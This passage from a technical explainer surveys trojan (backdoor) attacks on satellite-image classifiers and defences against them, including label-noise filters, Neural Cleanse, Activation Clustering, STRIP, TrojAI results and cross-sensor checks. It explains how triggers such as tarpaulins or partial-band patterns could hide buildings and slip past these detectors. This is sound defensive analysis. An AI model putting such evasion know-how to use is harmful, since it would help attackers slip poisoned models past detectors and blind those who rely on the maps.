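Software can also look for labels that don't fit their images. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing data sets*, compared three such filters on UC Merced and a tenth of EuroSAT. Both collections have carefully checked labels, so the researchers could falsify some of them and count how many each filter found. All three filters need the training data and a model trained on it:

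- TopoFilter links each tile to the tiles with the most similar internal features. In each class, it keeps the largest connected group and discards the outliers.
- Area under the Margin (AuM) follows each tile through training. The margin is the logit of the tile's given label minus the highest logit of any other label. The filter discards tiles whose average margin is low.
- Confident Learning trains models on part of the data and applies them to the rest. It flags a tile when a model confidently prefers a different label.

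The researchers falsified 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the labels in three ways. In the simplest, a tile was equally likely to get any wrong label. In the other two, some classes had more errors than others, and the false labels were either spread over many classes or concentrated in a few. The concentrated errors were the hardest to find.

When 10% of the labels were false, no filter left more than 1.76% of all labels wrong. At 30%, the worst result was 11.28% wrong. False labels at the 10% level lowered the classifier's accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and filtering recovered 2.6 of those points. The filters worked poorly at 70%, where cleaning sometimes lowered accuracy. TopoFilter found the largest share of the false labels in 13 of the 24 settings, while Confident Learning found the smallest share in 23.

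These are good results for accidental errors, but the tiles an attacker mislabels share a trigger, which the model can learn to associate with the false label. Suppose a building tile is labeled "no building" by accident. Because thousands of similar roofs are labeled correctly, the model might give the tile a logit of 2 for "building" and −1 for "no building". The margin is −3, and AuM discards the tile. Now suppose the tile is one of 40 with a yellow square and the same false label. Once the model has learned the trigger, the logits might be 0 for "building" and 4 for "no building", which gives a margin of +4. AuM could still catch the tile if the model learned the trigger late in training, because the filter averages the margin over the whole run.

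Confident Learning has the same weakness, because the models that check a triggered tile have trained on other triggered tiles. TopoFilter might do better if the triggered tiles form a small group separate from the rest of the class. Kröber and colleagues did not test triggers, but they suggest testing errors that depend on what an image shows, which would be closer to an attacker relabelling houses with pools.

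Their lowest noise level, 10%, is also high for an attack. The label-only attack GCB needed false labels on well under 1% of its photographs.

Label filters can't be expected to catch an attacker who keeps the labels true. For example, an image of a field with a tarpaulin, correctly labeled "no building", has a high margin, and its internal features in the model are close to those of other empty fields.

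### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, searches a finished model for a trigger. It needs the weights and some clean images but not the training data, so users can run it on a model they bought. It doesn't depend on how the trojan got in, so in principle it can find one that an attacker planted using correctly labeled images.

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trojan makes its target label unusually easy to produce, so it looks for such a label. Making a clean model label every tile "River" would require changing a large part of each tile, but a small patch is enough if the model contains a trojan aimed at "River".

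For a clean image x, it computes an altered image x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ. Here Δ is a pattern and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a label y and treat it as the attacker's target.
2. Adjust m and Δ to minimise ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m| over the clean images. The first term is the model's loss when the correct answer is taken to be y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The aim is the smallest trigger that gives at least 99% of the images the label y.
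3. Repeat this for every label and record the size of each mask.
4. Look for a mask that is much smaller than the others.

The last step uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The method reports a trojan if a label's mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

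Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 8, 38, 40, 41, 43, 45, 46, 48, 50 and 52 pixels, with "River" at 8. The median is 44 and the MAD is 4. The index for "River" is 36 ÷ 5.93 = 6.1, far above the threshold, and no other label exceeds 1.4.

This rule can never flag the building classifier, because it has only two labels. If the masks measure 8 and 44 pixels, the median is 26, and both sizes lie 18 pixels from it. The MAD is 18, so both labels have an index of 18 ÷ (1.4826 × 18) = 0.67. The result is the same for any two different sizes. A user would have to train several clean models on trusted tiles and check whether the suspect model's mask for "no building" is smaller than theirs.

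Some of the attacks in earlier sections also violate the method's assumptions. Dräger and colleagues' wavelet trigger covers the whole tile and moves each class to the next one, so it has neither a small patch nor a single target label. A trigger that works on only one class is also a problem, because the method searches for a patch that works on nearly all images.

### Activation Clustering, fine-pruning and STRIP

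Activation Clustering uses the trained model to look for poisoned tiles in the training data. For each label, the user runs all the tiles with that label through the model and records the activations of its last layers. Software then compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits the tiles into groups. In the building example, the 40 relabelled tiles show roofs with a yellow square, while the other "no building" tiles show empty land, so the two kinds may produce different activations.

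A silhouette score measures how clear the split is. For each tile, a is its average distance to the other tiles in its group, and b is its average distance to the tiles in the other group. The tile's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a is 1 and b is 5, the score is 0.8, which suggests poisoning, but if a is 4 and b is 5, the score is only 0.2.

The method could raise false alarms on overhead images because a label such as "no building" covers forests, lakes and car parks, which may form clear groups even in untampered data. It could also miss correctly labelled images of fields with a tarpaulin, because their activations may look like those of any other field image.

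Fine-pruning is meant to remove a trojan without first checking whether there is one. The user runs clean images through the model, deletes the neurons that contribute least to its normal task, and trains the rest on clean images to restore accuracy. This works only if the neurons that respond to the trigger are mostly inactive on clean images. In a model for overhead images, a neuron that responds to a bright square used as a trigger may also respond to bright roofs.

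STRIP checks each new image for a trigger while the classifier is in use. It needs some clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not the weights or the training data, so a customer of an online service could run it. It blends the new image with several clean ones and measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend. Blending makes an ordinary image hard to classify, but a strong trigger may still produce the attacker's label every time.

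STRIP measures the model's uncertainty about each blended image as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each label. The entropy is 0.88 bits if the model assigns two labels probabilities of 70% and 30%, and 0.08 bits if it assigns them 99% and 1%. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and rejects an image whose average is unusually low. It cannot detect a trojan before someone uses the trigger, and blending may hide a faint trigger.

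### Results on overhead collections

Islam and colleagues tested eight defences on their trojaned EuroSAT models. The table covers the models with the trigger in all 13 bands. They tested most defences on nine models, one for each trigger size from 2 to 10 pixels, and Neural Cleanse on four types of network.

| Defence | What it does | Trojans found or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Finds the smallest trigger for each label | 8 of 35 |
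| TABOR | Does the same, with extra penalties for large or scattered triggers | 2 of 9 |
| Pixel Backdoor | Searches for a few altered pixels without using a mask | 1 of 9 |
| DeepInspect | Trains a generator to produce triggers | 2 of 9 |
| GangSweep | Also trains a generator | 2 of 9 |
| Activation Clustering | Groups the training tiles by their activations | 1 of 9 |
| Fine-pruning | Deletes little-used neurons | 0 of 9 |
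| STRIP | Blends new images with clean ones | 6 of 9 |

TABOR, Pixel Backdoor, DeepInspect and Activation Clustering together succeeded in 6 of 36 cases. That count is generous because TABOR flagged more than one label as the attacker's target in both of its successes.

Neural Cleanse's performance depended heavily on the type of network. It found 5 of 9 trojans in EfficientNet and none in ResNet-56. On Sat-4, Sat-6 and So2Sat, it found 12 of 51, ranging from 6 of 9 for a ResNet-20 on Sat-4 to none of 9 for a simple network on Sat-6. It may have missed trojans because clean overhead models also have labels that are easy to reach. If the masks for clean labels vary widely in size, the MAD is large and the attacker's label no longer stands out.

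Putting the trigger in only some bands made it harder to detect. In one example with a 9-pixel square in the six "important" bands, Neural Cleanse produced a trigger much larger than the one it found for the all-band attack, and similar to the one it produced for a clean model. Neural Cleanse uses the same mask for every band, so it cannot reproduce a trigger that exists in only six of them.

STRIP failed on 3 of 9 models with the trigger in all bands, 4 of 9 with it in the less important bands and 6 of 9 with it in the important ones. However, Islam and colleagues counted any false acceptance rate above 1% as a failure. This rate normally means the share of triggered images that pass the check, although the paper's definition is unclear. In 9 of the 13 failures, the rate was below 10%, so if it has its usual meaning, STRIP still stopped more than 90% of triggered images in those cases.

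The paper's tables don't fully support the claim in its abstract that no method could defend against the trigger in selected bands. STRIP met the strict 1% limit on 8 of the 18 models with that trigger, and GangSweep found one trojan, but fine-pruning failed in every case.

The tables omit the share of clean images that STRIP rejected, so they cannot show how useful it would be in practice. A check can let few triggered images pass simply by rejecting nearly every image. The false acceptance rate also varies erratically: with the trigger in all bands, it was 44.7% for a 9-pixel square and 0% for a 10-pixel one. Each figure seems to come from a single model, so chance in training may affect the rate more than the size of the square does.

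Islam and colleagues also tried to remove the trojans. They pasted the triggers from Neural Cleanse onto clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the models further on these images, so that the models would unlearn the link between the trigger and "River". This lowered the attack success rate to 20% or less in five of the nine models with the trigger in all bands and four of the nine with it in the less important bands. Some rates fell to about 10%. If the test included river images, which make up about a tenth of EuroSAT, a rate that low may mean the trojan was completely removed.

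The method worked on only one of the nine models with the trigger in the important bands, and the attack's success rate stayed at 95% or higher in six of them. The researchers had also told the software which label the attacker chose. A user who relied on Neural Cleanse to identify that label would usually fail.

Brewer had earlier tried Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering on the UC Merced and road-quality models and found both generally ineffective. He proposed a diagnostic for detecting whether a model is vulnerable to poisoning, called Class Similarity-Enhanced Activation Clustering. As its name suggests, it combines Activation Clustering with a comparison of how similar the classes are. Adding this comparison makes sense because the success of his attack depended strongly on the classes. If the model already represents two classes similarly, a split within one of them may come from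 ordinary confusion between them rather than from tampering.

*Detecting trojans in satellite imagery AI applications* (Vaidyanathan and Danet, 2022) gives the best reported figure for overhead images, 89% accuracy in detecting trojans in land-use classifiers. Its method uses a generative adversarial network, requires no firm assumptions about the trigger's size or pattern or the attacker's target, and doesn't depend on the type of network. But users can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the errors were false alarms.

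### The TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research programme TrojAI tested detectors on a much larger scale. It produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Research teams submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme examined only finished models and did not cover the search for poisoned training data.

Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model on any images. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when competing teams had similar clean and trojaned models for comparison. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, takes more computing time but was arguably the most successful in the competition, especially as the models grew.

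Detectors often did well on models like those used to develop them and worse on others. They were very sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data, which someone using a bought model may not know. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though not always on new models.

Clean models also caused many false alarms, because they had learned misleading patterns that behaved like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. An overhead classifier that linked blue ponds with "no building" would have a similar flaw.

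TrojAI included overhead images in a round for object detectors. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the round mixed synthetic street scenes with DOTA, a collection of aerial images, partly to learn how trojan detectors adapt to different kinds of images. Only two of the three types of object detector were trained on aerial images, because the third, DETR, was unstable in training. The classification rounds that Reese and colleagues describe used traffic signs in front of street scenes, so their results provide little evidence about whole satellite tiles.

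For removing trojans, the programme scored each method by its fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ attack success before) × (clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before)

If a repair lowers the attack success rate of the building classifier from 92% to 10% and its clean accuracy from 95% to 93%, the fidelity is 82/92 × 93/95 = 0.87. This score is high, but the trigger would still hide one building in ten.

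The next table gives results for street-sign classifiers. Weight pruning deletes parts of the classifier. The other two methods use a separate network, PSMA, which compares the classifier's activations on a new image with those on 300 reference images. One method rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the activations.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
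|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The last score may be slightly too high, since the report's text gives 0.94. Pruning left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%, so it is a poor precaution for a model that may have no trojan.

PSMA would take a lot of work to adapt to satellite tiles. Its developers trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, and a project using overhead images would probably have to build a similar collection. The choice of reference images also affects how well correction works. In a separate test, attacks still succeeded 17.8% of the time after correction with reference images of the same kind as the model's own, and 29.0% of the time with images from elsewhere.

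Other teams repaired the model by retraining it. Selective Amnesia first trains the model on clean images with random labels, until it no longer performs its normal task or responds to the trigger. It then trains the model on a small set of correctly labelled images to restore the normal task. This suits a user who has some trusted tiles but doesn't know the trigger.

One team blurred images before classifying them, assuming that triggers consist of fine detail. This is less promising for overhead images. A real tarpaulin used as a trigger is already blurred in a satellite image, and the classifier learned it in that form. The wavelet trigger has no fine detail to remove.

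Analysts may be able to recognise some of the triggers that such software recovers. In a competition that used everyday photographs, Reese and colleagues' FEUD method turned recovered patterns into clearer pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time and a strawberry patch 17% of the time. They recognised no trigger that changed the texture of the whole image more than 27% of the time. A recovered yellow rectangle might therefore lead an analyst to look for tarpaulins, but the analyst probably wouldn't recognise a wavelet blend.

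No method in the programme could guarantee that a trojan was gone. Reese and colleagues say that removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. A user who still has trusted tiles may be safer training a new model from trusted starting weights than repairing a suspect one.

### Checks that overhead images allow

Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, in several bands and with different sensors, so users of overhead classifiers can make some checks that users of street photographs cannot. Islam and colleagues did not include these checks among their eight defences, so the argument for them is based mainly on how the sensors work.

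The simplest check uses the bands. In a EuroSAT tile, every band has the same 10 m grid, but the satellite records the cirrus band in pixels 60 m wide. Real cirrus data therefore cannot contain a sharp square 20 m wide, and software could flag one before the tile reaches the classifier. It could also flag combinations of band values that hardly any real material could produce, such as those of the trigger in the "important" bands. These rules should catch many edited files, including the smaller triggers in Islam and colleagues' tests, but they cannot catch a trigger that is a real object.

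A user can also remove one group of bands at a time and see whether the classification changes. This needs a model that still works with bands missing, or several models that each use different bands. Lanier and colleagues propose a more drastic change, reducing the images to outlines before training. They intended this to prevent attackers from working out where the training images came from, not to stop trojans. It would remove the colour of a yellow tarpaulin but leave the tarpaulin's rectangular outline.

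Software can compare images of a site taken on different dates and send an analyst any image in which a previously reported building is missing. Snow, cloud and demolition will cause false alarms. The check misses a permanent trigger, such as a pool or a painted roof, and it cannot detect that a new building is missing because there are no earlier images of it. Czaja and colleagues tested repeated views only against evasion.

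A second optical sensor protects mainly against tampering with one supplier's files. A real tarpaulin appears in both sensors' images unless it is too small for the coarser sensor to resolve, and then most details of the house under it are lost too. The second classifier also needs its own training data, because two classifiers trained on the same poisoned map may make the same mistake.

A coloured sheet is less likely to hide a building from radar than from an optical classifier. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, which depends on shape, roughness and material, not colour. Walls and the ground beside them reflect strongly back to the satellite, while a thin, dry plastic sheet has little effect. If the optical classifier outputs "no building" but radar shows a strong echo, someone should check the tile. However, an attacker could use metal objects to change the echo,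 and the standard images from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites are too coarse to separate small houses.

So2Sat would be a convenient dataset for testing this, because it pairs Sentinel-1 radar with Sentinel-2 images of the same places. Islam and colleagues used only its optical bands. A tester could plant a trojan in an optical model, train a second model on the radar data, and count how often the two models disagree on triggered and ordinary tiles.

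A human analyst can spot a hidden building without recognising the trigger. The difficulty is choosing which tiles to show them, since people normally review what a classifier has found, and this trojan makes it miss buildings. If an older map shows the buildings, the analyst can review only those the classifier misses, which would include any that an attacker had hidden. In a city with 20,000 mapped buildings, each in its own tile, a model that misses 6% of them would leave 1,200 to check. At ten seconds per tile, this would take one analyst under three and a half hours.

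### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agency screens 1,000 classifiers from outside suppliers, and 10 of them contain trojans. Its detector flags 89% of the trojaned models and wrongly flags 11% of the clean ones, which matches the accuracy Vaidyanathan and Danet report if the two error rates are equal.

The table compares the agency's results with those the same detector would get on the 128 training models from TrojAI's round with aerial images. Half of those models contained trojans, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*.

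| | Agency, 1,000 models | TrojAI round, 128 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a trojan | 10 | 64 |
| Correct alarms | 9 | 57 |
| False alarms | 109 | 7 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 7.6% | 89% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The agency gets more false alarms because it has 990 clean models that the detector can wrongly flag. If π is the share of models with a trojan, s the share of those that the detector flags, and q the share of clean models that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is πs / (πs + (1 − π)q).

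The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 11% to 0.9% for half of the agency's alarms to be correct. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in testing, a tester would need about 330 clean models to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.9%. The TrojAI round's training set had 64 clean models.

The agency could run a second detector on the 118 flagged models. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it would flag 8 of the 9 trojaned models and 12 of the 109 clean ones, so 40% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The improvement would probably be smaller, because a natural trojan in a clean model could trigger both detectors.

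The agency could then ask the suppliers of the 20 remaining models for their training data, or train replacements from its own tiles. Two of the ten trojaned models would have passed the screening, so the agency should also have analysts review the mapped buildings that its accepted models do not detect.
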